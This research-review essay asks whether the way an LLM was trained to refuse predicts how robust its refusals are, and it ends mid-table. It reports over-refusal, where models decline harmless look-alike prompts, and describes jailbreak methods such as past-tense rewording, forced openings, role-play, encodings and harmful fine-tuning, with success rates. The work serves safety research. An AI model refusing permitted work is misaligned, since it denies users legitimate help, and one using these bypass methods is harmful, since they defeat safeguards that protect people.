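# Does the Way a Refusal Was Trained Predict How Robust It Is?

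## Refusals and the four ways of training them

A refusal is an answer in which a language model declines to do what the user asked. Chatbots such as ChatGPT refuse requests for help with theft, weapons or harassment because their developers trained them to. Developers train refusals in four main ways. The model can copy example refusals, learn which of two answers is better, reason from a written policy before it answers, or write its own answers for a grader to score. Any of the four can produce a model that refuses a plainly worded harmful request. It is much less clear whether the refusals hold equally well when someone rewords the request, forces the answer to start with different words than usual, or trains the model further. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, noted that there was little systematic comparison of the training styles.

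### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model works on short pieces of text called tokens. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. When the model starts to answer a request, "Sorry" and "Sure" each have some probability of coming first. Training changes refusals by raising or lowering probabilities like these.

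The probabilities first take shape in pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one case in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, and two shorter stages on more selected text followed. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly. Ordinary next-token prediction does not penalize a continuation for being harmful, so if questions about picking locks usually come before explanations of how to do it, the base model will tend to produce an explanation. Post-training, which is all the training after that point, teaches the model to follow instructions and, among much else, to refuse.

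Base models refuse more often than this account suggests, though. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a study on the forum LessWrong, put 100 harmful requests to three base models and found that they refused 48% on average, against 90% for the chat versions. This is probably partly because web text now contains a lot of chatbot output, including refusals. But there must be other causes, because one of the three, LLaMA 1, was trained on text older than ChatGPT and still refused about half the time, often by saying that it did not understand or was unable to help. Refusal rates vary widely among newer base models. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), a Qwen base model refused 97.5% of plain harmful requests, a LLaMA model 47.5% and a Ministral model 29.5%. Developers can also design pretraining for safety. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports harmful answers 44% of the time from a standard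 base model and 11% from one pretrained this way. So post-training usually builds on an existing tendency to refuse, and some of the strength of a finished refusal may come from the base model.

### What counts as a refusal

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) sorted responses by hand into three kinds. In a full refusal, the model states that it will not answer, even if it also suggests something else. Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer, however inaccurate. A partial refusal mixes the two, as when a model declines in its first sentence and then answers.

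A safe partial answer fits this scheme badly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between a direct answer, a refusal that points to alternatives, and a general answer that omits operational detail. Under this policy, a question about car thieves' tactics may get only a broad overview of well-known methods. Someone counting refusals would score that overview as a failure to refuse, even though it would be scored as safe in a count of harmful answers.

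Inability is easy to mistake for refusal. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, separate a model's willingness to help from its capability, because a useful harmful answer needs both. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a base model that "refused" all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa because it wrote the language too poorly to produce harmful content. An automatic grader rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and the same model was unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless Hausa prompts. Blank output can also be mistaken for refusal, so Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, do not count a missing answer as a successful refusal.

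Finally, a refusal may not come from the model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes defenses built into the model from external ones, such as a separate filter that blocks the request or the answer. The two may look the same to the user, but a block by a filter is no evidence about how the model learned to refuse.

### One request through four kinds of training

Kim and colleagues' training examples include a request to learn how to steal people's wallets. The request is mild enough to use here to illustrate each method.

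In imitation training, which most papers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model is given a request and a finished refusal that it didn't write, often one from another model. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced the WildJailbreak dataset, for which GPT-4 wrote 50,050 direct harmful requests and GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals. Training raises the probability of each token in the refusal. The example contains no pickpocketing advice, so nothing in it marks such advice as wrong. If the refusal gives no reason, the model can learn only from the pairing of that request with those words. The model also never writes its own answer during this training, so the example doesn't correct what it might say after a different opening.

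Preference optimization trains the model on a bad answer as well as a good one. The wallet request now comes with two replies, a refusal labelled as preferred and a set of pickpocketing tips labelled as rejected, and training makes the refusal more probable relative to the tips. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) samples three answers to each harmful prompt from the model itself and forms a pair when at least one is a refusal and another is unsafe. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on such pairs. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes DPO as a way to avoid that step. In both methods, the label records which reply was preferred but not why. The refusal might have been preferred because theft harms people, or because it was short and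 polite. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) makes the related criticism that even when developers have a written safety policy, RLHF uses it only to produce labels and never gives the model the text.

Policy-reasoning training is OpenAI's response to that complaint. Developers put the relevant part of the policy in the prompt with the wallet request, and a reasoning model works out that the user wants help with theft, that the policy disallows such help, and that the answer should decline. Then they delete the policy from the prompt and train the model to produce both the reasoning, which refers to the policy, and the refusal from the request alone. A round of reinforcement learning follows, with a grader that has access to the policy. When a real user later asks about wallets, the model doesn't see the policy and has to reconstruct the rule from what it learned. The method needs no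 human-written answers, so it is easy to scale, but the quality of the examples depends on the model that generates them and the grader that filters them.

Outcome-based training gives the model a request but no correct answer to copy. In Kim and colleagues' version, the model writes eight attempts, each with some reasoning followed by an answer. An automatic moderation service rates how harmful each answer is, and training makes the attempts with better scores more probable. The model gets no explanation of its score, and the safety score doesn't directly assess the reasoning because it depends only on the final answer. Pickpocketing tips would score badly. A considered refusal would score well, but so would a blank reply or a remark about the weather. Kim and colleagues found that training on harmful prompts alone also made the model more likely to refuse harmless ones, so they mixed in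 harmless requests with a separate score for helpfulness.

### Most models are mixtures

Few deployed models learned to refuse in only one of these ways. Olmo 3 went through imitation training, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and its safety data overlaps between stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists one safety dataset, CoCoNot, as supplying 10,957 examples for imitation and 2,203 for DPO. Policy-reasoning training contains an imitation stage and a scored stage by design. Kim and colleagues also begin with imitation, on about 3,600 examples of reasoning. A single training step can also mix methods. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes ORPO as combining imitation of the preferred answer with a contrast against the rejected one.

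This makes it hard to say where a particular refusal came from. Latif and colleagues tested the released stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model on a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. After imitation training the figure was 3.0%; it rose after DPO, and the final model, after reinforcement learning, stood at 3.9%. A label such as "trained with reinforcement learning" would be accurate for that model and quite misleading about its refusals, since nearly the whole drop had happened two stages earlier. (The stages also used different data, so the sequence does not rank the methods.)

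### How researchers measure refusals

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. Lower is safer. Its counterpart is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses because they resemble harmful ones. The first number means little without the second. Suppose a test has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, and compare a model that refuses everything with one that makes a few mistakes in each direction:

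| | Harmful requests answered | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses everything | 0 of 200 | 0% | 250 of 250 | 100% |
| Makes some mistakes | 8 of 200 | 4% | 15 of 250 | 6% |

A model that refuses every request is useless, but it gets a perfect score if the only measure is attack success rate. Some real models come close to this. In Ettinger and colleagues' safety tests, K2-V2 refused 99.6% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. *WildTeaming at Scale* deliberately produced a similar effect by using only harmful requests in a model's safety training. The model had an attack success rate of 0.2% on disguised requests and an over-refusal rate of 54.4%. When the training data also included harmless look-alikes, these rates were 1.7% and 1.6%. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues,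 2026) uses matched sets of biology prompts that differ only in how risky they are, because ranking current models by refusal rate alone can put them in the wrong order.

Four test sets recur in this field. HarmBench lists 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images. StrongREJECT, from Souly and colleagues, has 313 questions in six categories that the major developers all forbid, chosen so that a grader can check the quality of an answer. Neither includes harmless requests, so researchers can't use them to detect a model that refuses everything. WildJailbreak's test portion has 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that look like attacks. XSTest, an early test dedicated to over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe counterparts. Meta's Llama 2 chat model,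 with its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%.

Someone or something still has to decide whether each answer was harmful. People are slow and expensive, so most studies use an automatic judge. The earliest judges searched for stock phrases and counted an attack as successful if the answer did not open with one. Souly and colleagues found that this overstated harm by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with human ratings, since plenty of answers that skip the apology are useless or incoherent. Their own judge, a language model with a rubric, gives zero to any refusal and otherwise averages two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the answer is:

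score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 or 0, and each rating runs from 0 to 1. A vague answer that isn't a refusal, with ratings of 0.25 and 0.75, scores 0.5. Phrase matching would have counted it as a complete success.

Better judges still make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels on 400 answers. The StrongREJECT rubric matched the human labels 89.5% of the time, HarmBench's purpose-trained classifier 88.3%, and JADES, the best of the six, 92.3%. General chat models used as judges can do far worse. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), three of them flagged between 6% and 65% of the answers that people had marked harmful, while a dedicated classifier flagged 97% but also raised more false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found no consistent relation between individual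 judges' scores and human ratings.

Errors of that size can reverse a comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) recounts an attack on two Anthropic models. A rule-based judge put the attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made Haiku look safer. A ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% and 36%, which reversed the order. Mazeika and colleagues also showed that under phrase matching, the number of tokens a model may generate can change the attack success rate by up to 30%. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking training methods, and even within one paper, a gap of a few points may reflect the judge more than the training.

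## What it means for a refusal to be robust

A model can keep refusing under one kind of pressure and give in under another. Researchers call refusals robust in at least five senses, which differ in what the attacker changes:

| Refusals hold under | What the attacker changes | Who can do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reframing | The wording, format, language or stated purpose of the request | Any user |
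| A forced opening | The first words of the answer, which the attacker writes and the model continues | Anyone running the model, and users of some programming interfaces |
| Optimized strings | Nonsense text added to the request, which a search program found by trial and error | Any user, once the string exists |
| Further training | The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts | Anyone with the weights or access to a fine-tuning service |
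| Activation edits | The intermediate numbers that the model computes as it runs | Anyone with the weights |

There is no strong reason to expect models to rank in the same order across all five. A forced opening comes after the model has read the request, so training that makes a model better at spotting harmful requests may not help against it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports that a forced opening cut one small model's refusals from 100% to 3%. Further training changes the model and activation edits change its computation, so either could remove a refusal that no rewording of the request would get past.

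GPT-4o resists optimized strings better than GPT-3.5 Turbo does, but it is more vulnerable to requests rewritten in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested both models against both attacks and used the same judge throughout. The strings succeeded on 1% of requests against GPT-4o and 47% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the past-tense rewrites succeeded on 65% and 47%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested R2D2, a model whose developers had trained it specifically against optimized strings. According to a different judge, direct requests succeeded against R2D2 23% of the time and past-tense requests 98% of the time.

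The ranking of models can also change from one reframing attack to another. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, found that a popular role-play prompt got GPT-4 to give harmful answers to 75% of test requests and Claude v1.3 to give none. An attack that disguised sensitive phrases worked more often on Claude (59%) than on GPT-4 (34%). *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on GPT-5.1 with the same test setup and judge. The average success rate was 29.5%, but rates for individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. In a parallel from AI agent security, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compared a ranking based on one route of attack with a ranking based on the worse of two routes, and 15 of 78 pairs of models changed order.

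The kinds of robustness are somewhat related, though. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) applied 11 attacks to 65 models and found that a few underlying dimensions described most of the variation. The amount of suppressed biology knowledge recovered by harmless fine-tuning correlated with a model's weakness to a separate set of prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute. Recovering suppressed knowledge isn't the same as overcoming a refusal, but a bad result on one kind of test is probably some evidence about the others, though not enough to rank models by.

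### The argument that origin predicts robustness

Suppose someone knows only how a model learned to refuse. The argument that this is informative has three premises:

1. Different training signals favour different internal rules for when to refuse.
2. Some of these rules track the wording of a request, and others track its meaning.
3. Rules that track meaning survive reframing.

If all three hold, the training method is evidence about the rule, and the rule is evidence about what happens when someone rewords a request. A "rule" here is a description of which requests the model refuses, and the model needn't contain anything like a written instruction. The argument applies only to reframing, since a rule that tracked meaning perfectly might still be easy to bypass with a forced opening or erase with further training.

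### Two rules that fit the same examples

Ordinary training data can fail to separate a wording rule from a meaning rule. Take 1,000 plainly worded harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. Every harmful prompt contains at least one word from a list of alarming words, such as "steal" or "weapon", and no harmless prompt does. The wording rule is to refuse whenever a listed word appears. The meaning rule is to refuse whenever the user wants help causing harm. Now add 50 harmful prompts that avoid every word on the list:

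| | Errors by the wording rule | Errors by the meaning rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 plainly worded harmful prompts | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 harmless prompts | 0 | 0 |
| 50 reframed harmful prompts | 50 | 0 |

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the model's behaviour is from the desired behaviour. For the decision to refuse or answer, the loss on the first 2,000 prompts has the form

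L = ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(x₂₀₀₀), y₂₀₀₀)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's decision on prompt i, yᵢ is the right decision, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. The two rules make the same decision on every one of these prompts, so every term is the same and so is L, whatever penalty the developers choose. A million more prompts of the same kind would leave the tie in place. The 50 reframed prompts break it, even though they are only 2.4% of the enlarged set. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination: the evidence fits more than one rule and can't select between them.

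Something else must then determine which rule the model learns from the first 2,000 prompts, such as which rule is easier to learn or what the base model already represents. The training method could matter, because some methods score more than the decision whether to refuse. Imitation training scores every token of the example answer. If that answer explains what is wrong with the particular request, the model can't predict it from a list of alarming words alone, so training may favor the rule that doesn't rely on those words, even without reframed prompts. Policy-reasoning training might have the same effect.

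Something close to the example has happened with classifiers trained to judge answers. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that none of the answers to harmful prompts in one training set, WildGuardMix, both contained a refusal and was harmful. Those examples therefore don't separate "this answer refuses" from "this answer is safe". When the researchers added a refusal phrase to the start of harmful answers, all seven classifiers they compared changed some of their verdicts to harmless.

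### Do different signals produce different rules?

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, provide good evidence for premise 1. They fine-tuned base models on the same harmful requests with different versions of the answer. One version had a stock refusal followed by an explanation, and another had the explanation alone. With either version, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 2% of the plainly harmful requests in AdvBench, an older test set. But it answered 39% of the safe prompts in XSTest that sound dangerous when trained with the stock refusal, and 71% when trained on explanations alone. Explanations that named the specific harm also worked better than ones that referred to "such a request" (80% against 66%). Training on the stock phrase apparently made the models rely more on surface cues.

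However, all of those models learned by imitation. The experiment shows that the text of the answers can change the rule, but not that the training method (imitation, preferences, policy reasoning or outcome scores) does. Two models trained with the same method could differ more than two trained with different methods.

The main objection to premise 1 is that post-training may only activate a rule the base model already has, so four different signals could all activate the same rule. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gives this objection some support. When the researchers started a base model's answers with an apology, all but seven of its answers to unsafe prompts were refusals, and none of those seven was harmful. This fits with the refusals that other base models give without any cue. But the result is weak evidence that the base model distinguishes requests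 it should refuse from others, since a refusal is a natural way to continue an apology whatever the request.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models with the same training can fail on different attacks. So even a complete description of the training wouldn't be enough to predict which rewordings get through, though it might still predict how often rewordings succeed on average.

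### Wording and meaning as a matter of degree

Real models seem to respond to both wording and meaning, although Premise 2 suggests two separate kinds of rule. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added one alarming but unrelated word to harmful requests that eight models otherwise tended to answer. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. When they replaced a single word with a synonym in harmless requests that the models wrongly refused, refusals fell by 3 to 28 points. If the models had responded only to meaning, their refusal rates would not have changed in either test.

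Kwon's results put more weight on meaning. His test crossed harm with vocabulary, using 120 prompts for each of the four combinations, on two small models. The figures are the share of prompts refused:

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, alarming words | 100% | 66% |
| Harmful, no alarming words | 100% | 59% |
| Harmless, alarming words | 59% | 12% |

For harmless prompts without alarming words, Qwen's rate was 8%. Harm mattered more than vocabulary in both models, but vocabulary still had an effect.

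These findings are compatible. Kwon's harmful requests were blunt, and Qwen refused all of them, so an alarming word could not raise the refusal rate. Zhang and colleagues picked requests near the boundary between refusing and complying. Wording probably matters most when the model could go either way, which are the cases an attacker looks for.

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) report a far larger effect of wording. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite harmful requests without alarming language while keeping the intent, and the average attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54% on AdvBench. They conclude that refusals depend largely on alarming cues. The increase is hard to attribute to wording alone, because the rewriting also moved real people and places into games and other fictional settings. A model could have answered because it treated the request as one about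 fiction.

### When a model recognises harm and answers anyway

Premise 3 assumes that a model which recognises harm will refuse. One of the two failure modes of safety training that Wei and colleagues described, competing objectives, directly challenges this assumption. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a request that sets these aims against each other. The model may recognise the harm but follow the instructions anyway. In one test, instructions that restricted how GPT-4 could phrase its answer led to harmful answers on 25% of requests. Inverting the instructions reduced this to zero, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the effect.

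The other failure Wei and colleagues describe is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form in which it never learned to refuse. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of requests in a text encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read. GPT-4's greater ability had made it vulnerable in a new way, which is partly why they argued that larger models would not fix the problem. They also did not think that training against known attacks was enough. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack they tried, but for each of the 32 requests in their main test set, at least one other attack worked.

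Mismatched generalization looks like the earlier example on a larger scale, with encoded text in place of the 50 missing prompts. But a model can also fail on an unfamiliar form when it has the relevant information. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested harmful requests in 18 languages. With plain translation, the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 8% in languages with the most training data and over 70% in those with much less. (Any response that wasn't a refusal counted as a success, so some of these answers may have been useless.) A probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones in all but the rarest languages.

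A defender of premise 3 could reply that the model's refusal rule never tracked meaning in those languages, regardless of what a probe can find in the activations. That may be right, but if we can only tell that a rule tracks meaning by seeing it survive reframing, premise 3 is true by definition and predicts nothing. The argument needs a separate test of what the rule tracks.

### From the past-tense study to current models

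Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed in 2024 that rephrasing a harmful request as a question about the past can be enough to get past a refusal. They used a language model to rephrase 100 requests this way, with up to 20 attempts at each. The success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88%, and a single attempt worked 57% of the time. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose from 0% to 53%. It rose from 2% to 78% against OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason about policies, although that model's answers were often less specific.

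GPT-3.5 Turbo could evidently learn to refuse past-tense requests once its training data included examples. It was fine-tuned on ordinary conversations mixed with past-tense versions of half the requests, each followed by a stock refusal. When refusals made up 5% of the data, the success rate on the other half fell from 74% to 0%, but over-refusal rose from 3% to 22%. When they made up 2%, the success rate was 24% and over-refusal was 6%.

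Tense still mattered at the end of 2025. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, put 60 requests to three models in English and Hausa, with different time frames. These are the shares of responses that an automatic judge rated safe:

| | Present | Past | Future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.8% | 15.8% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.0% | 12.5% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.2% | 18.3% | 66.7% |

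The low figures for the present tense are not comparable with the 2024 results. Many of the requests were mild, such as questions about cheating in exams, and a model might reasonably answer a historical question about that. The difference between tenses is more informative because the underlying requests were the same, and all three models differed in the same direction.

Some 2026 models do much better against another kind of reframing. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a single persuasive rewording succeeded 0.42% of the time against Claude Fable 5, 3.00% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% against Claude Fable 5.1. The study used a strict standard, counting an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judges called the answer harmful. These results show that a current model can resist one kind of reframing most of the time. But persuasion is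 a different test from a change of tense, so the older weakness may remain.

Such results are hard to attribute to any particular training method, because filters may account for some of the refusals. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the o1 models, input filters blocked 78% of the present-tense requests and 27% of the past-tense ones before the model could answer.

### Predictor or cause

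If models trained with policy reasoning resisted reframing better than models trained by imitation, the training method would predict robustness but might not cause it. Developers who use policy reasoning may also collect more varied harmful requests, start from stronger base models or spend longer on testing. An imitation-trained model with the same advantages might be just as robust.

Changing the training data can have a large effect even when the method stays the same. In the study of identically trained models, switching to a second safety dataset lowered average vulnerability from 0.49 to 0.25, although the researchers had predicted an increase. Kim and Kim found that an average of 27% of attacks succeeded against Mistral-7B after training on stock refusals alone, compared with 15% after training on explanations alone. The past-tense repair is perhaps the clearest case. It trained the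 model to imitate one stock sentence, about the crudest signal available, and it worked because the prompts included the previously missing past tense.

For someone choosing between finished models, it may be enough that the training method predicts robustness, at least until developers stop pairing that method with better data. A developer deciding what to change needs to know whether the method itself causes the robustness. To test this, researchers can train the same base model on the same prompts with different methods, but they can't make all the training text identical without removing part of what makes the methods different. Preference optimization needs rejected answers that imitation never uses, and policy-reasoning training adds pages of reasoning to the examples.

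## Refusals that depend on the first few words

Comparing training methods can reveal a difference only if the methods teach the model different things, and in one important respect they may not. Many chat models seem to refuse mainly by changing the first few words of the answer, and if the answer starts some other way, they continue it much as the base model would. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) named this shallow safety alignment. The paper calls safety training shallow if it changes the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the answer, just enough to produce a basic refusal. It calls the training deep if the model can recover from a harmful start by returning to a refusal.

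Depth describes where in the answer a refusal takes effect, not what in the request sets it off.

### Measuring depth token by token

The usual measure is the KL divergence between the chat model and its base model, which researchers compute separately at each position k of an answer:

D(k) = Σ P_chat(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) × ln [ P_chat(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ]

Here x is the request, y₁…yₖ₋₁ are the tokens of the answer so far, and the sum runs over every token v that could come next. Suppose the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1 at the first position, and the chat model gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.1) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.9), or about 2.22. If the two models give every token the same probability at position 20, the divergence there is zero.

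Qi and colleagues paired each of the 330 harmful requests in a test set called HEx-PHI with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. By position 20, both models have read the request and 19 tokens of the harmful answer, so D(20) measures how far safety training changed what the model does at that point.

For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, with a divergence of about 1.8 early in the answer and 0.5 later. Since 0.5 isn't zero, shallowness is a matter of degree. It also isn't specific to safety, since earlier work that Qi and colleagues cite found that chat models and base models generally differ less as an answer gets longer.

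### What an opening can do by itself

Qi and colleagues tested how much of a chat model's safety a base model could get from an opening alone. They forced two base models to start their answers with a few words of refusal and had GPT-4 judge the results. These are the shares of harmful answers:

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
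| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The corresponding chat models, with no forced opening, gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time. Forcing the base models to start with five words of refusal therefore brought their rates close to those of the chat models. Like the base model that continued an apology in the earlier study, they may not have recognised the harm. The result does mean that safety training could get a good score by teaching little more than the opening. The chat models' answers are consistent with that explanation. Llama-2-7B-Chat started with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests, and Gemma's chat model started with "I am unable" on 96.7%.

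Forcing a harmful opening on the chat model had the opposite effect. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40. Even with 40 tokens, it avoided a fully harmful answer in 43% of cases, so its training had some effect beyond the opening.

Shallowness may also explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so easily. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The gradient, which determines how each step changes the model's weights, was largest for the first few tokens, and the model's probabilities for those tokens also changed the most.

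Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals less, perhaps through the same mechanism. Chat models also learn stock openings for helpful answers, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", which many fine-tuning datasets leave out. Training on these datasets therefore produces large gradients on the first tokens again, which may disturb the refusal openings along with the helpful ones. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model to summarize dialogues, the rate of harmful answers reached 22.1% within ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600. In a similar run, making the first few steps smaller cut the final rate from 23.4% to 3.8%.

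They also tested the explanation directly, by penalizing changes to the model's probabilities during fine-tuning. With a strong penalty on the first five tokens and a weak one on the rest, training on the harmful examples raised the rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. With the weak penalty on every token, the rate was 86.2%. This is better evidence than the divergence curves because it shows that protecting the opening is enough to preserve most refusals of plain requests. The penalty works as a defense only if a company runs the fine-tuning itself, since anyone with the weights can leave it out.

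### Two training signals, one shortcut

Imitation training and reward-based training use very different signals, but both can stop at the opening.

Imitation training minimizes the sum of −ln p over the tokens of the example refusal, where p is the probability that the model gives to each token. Suppose the refusal has 20 tokens. The base model usually starts by answering, so it gives the first token of the refusal a probability of only 0.01. A refusal is easy to continue once it has started, so each of the other 19 tokens has a probability of 0.95:

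- Loss on the first token: −ln 0.01 = 4.61
- Loss on the other 19 tokens: 19 × −ln 0.95 = 0.97
- First token's share: 4.61 / (4.61 + 0.97) = 83%

Raising the first token's probability to 0.95 would remove more than four fifths of the total loss, while predicting the other 19 tokens perfectly would remove less than one fifth. Perfect predictions for those 19 tokens also wouldn't help against a forced opening, because they all continue a refusal. Qi and colleagues point out that people don't naturally write examples in which a refusal follows a harmful start.

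In RLHF and outcome-based training the model writes its own answers, so it might seem bound to meet its own bad openings and learn from them. But it meets them only while they are common. Suppose a refusal scores 1, a harmful answer scores 0, and after a compliant opening the model still refuses 10% of the time:

| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Compliant opening 50% of the time | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 |
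| Compliant opening 1% of the time | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.991 |
| The same 1%, but the model always recovers | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 = 1 |

Making the compliant opening rare gains 0.441. Learning to recover from it then gains only another 0.009, and the model could get most of that by making the opening even rarer. The model also has few examples to learn recovery from. If it writes eight attempts at each request, as in Kim and colleagues' training, about 92% of requests will produce no compliant opening and so no information about what should follow one. An attacker who can force the opening still gets a harmful answer 90% of the time, the same as before training.

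Preference optimization can also produce refusals that depend on the first few words, even though the rejected reply gives it harmful text to make less probable. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training can lower it by changing only the first token. If training lowers that token's probability from 0.5 to 0.0001 and leaves the rest unchanged, the harmful reply becomes 5,000 times less probable, but the model is just as likely to finish it once someone else supplies the first token.

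### Why later tokens change so little

The imitation example assumed that the base model can easily predict the later tokens of a refusal. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) based a proof about imitation training and DPO on a stronger form of this assumption. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean a model's tendency to continue a text in the direction it has already taken. Formally, they assume that for any small number ε, each training answer has a position after which the base model gives every next token a probability above 1 − ε. The assumption covers harmful answers as well as refusals.

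The proof starts from how a model turns raw token scores into probabilities. As a token's raw score increases, its probability p changes at a rate of p(1 − p). That rate is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so a small adjustment to the score hardly changes the probability when the model is nearly certain. Lyu and colleagues show that the rate for all tokens together is below √(2ε) at late positions. If changing the weights moves the raw scores at a rate of at most C, it moves the late probabilities at a rate of at most C√(2ε). The gradients for imitation and DPO both add up one term per token, and each term contains this rate, so late tokens each contribute little to the first training step. That step barely changes the late positions, so the model is still nearly certain there and the same reasoning applies to the next step. Repeating the argument requires small steps, a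 limit on the size of the gradient and a limit on how sharply the probabilities curve as the weights change.

The assumption is much stronger than what Lyu and colleagues observed. They measured two Llama base models on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and settled at around 0.5. They note that this is high for ordinary prose, which can usually continue in many ways. But at a probability of 0.5, ε is also 0.5 and the bound √(2ε) is 1, a limit that any set of probabilities satisfies. The bound also applies to each late token separately, so small contributions could add up over a long refusal. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover these models, though it may well describe the right tendency.

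Bach and colleagues blame the structure of the training loss. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so whatever in the model affects them gets gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token counts only towards its own. On this account the training signal decays along the answer and safety learning is left incomplete. Their evidence is what they call base-favored tokens, to which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. Most of these are punctuation, formatting and common words. When they penalized such tokens during generation, the success rate of a short forced opening against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Further training on the same principle, tested with longer openings, gave mixed results:

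| Success of a forced opening | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
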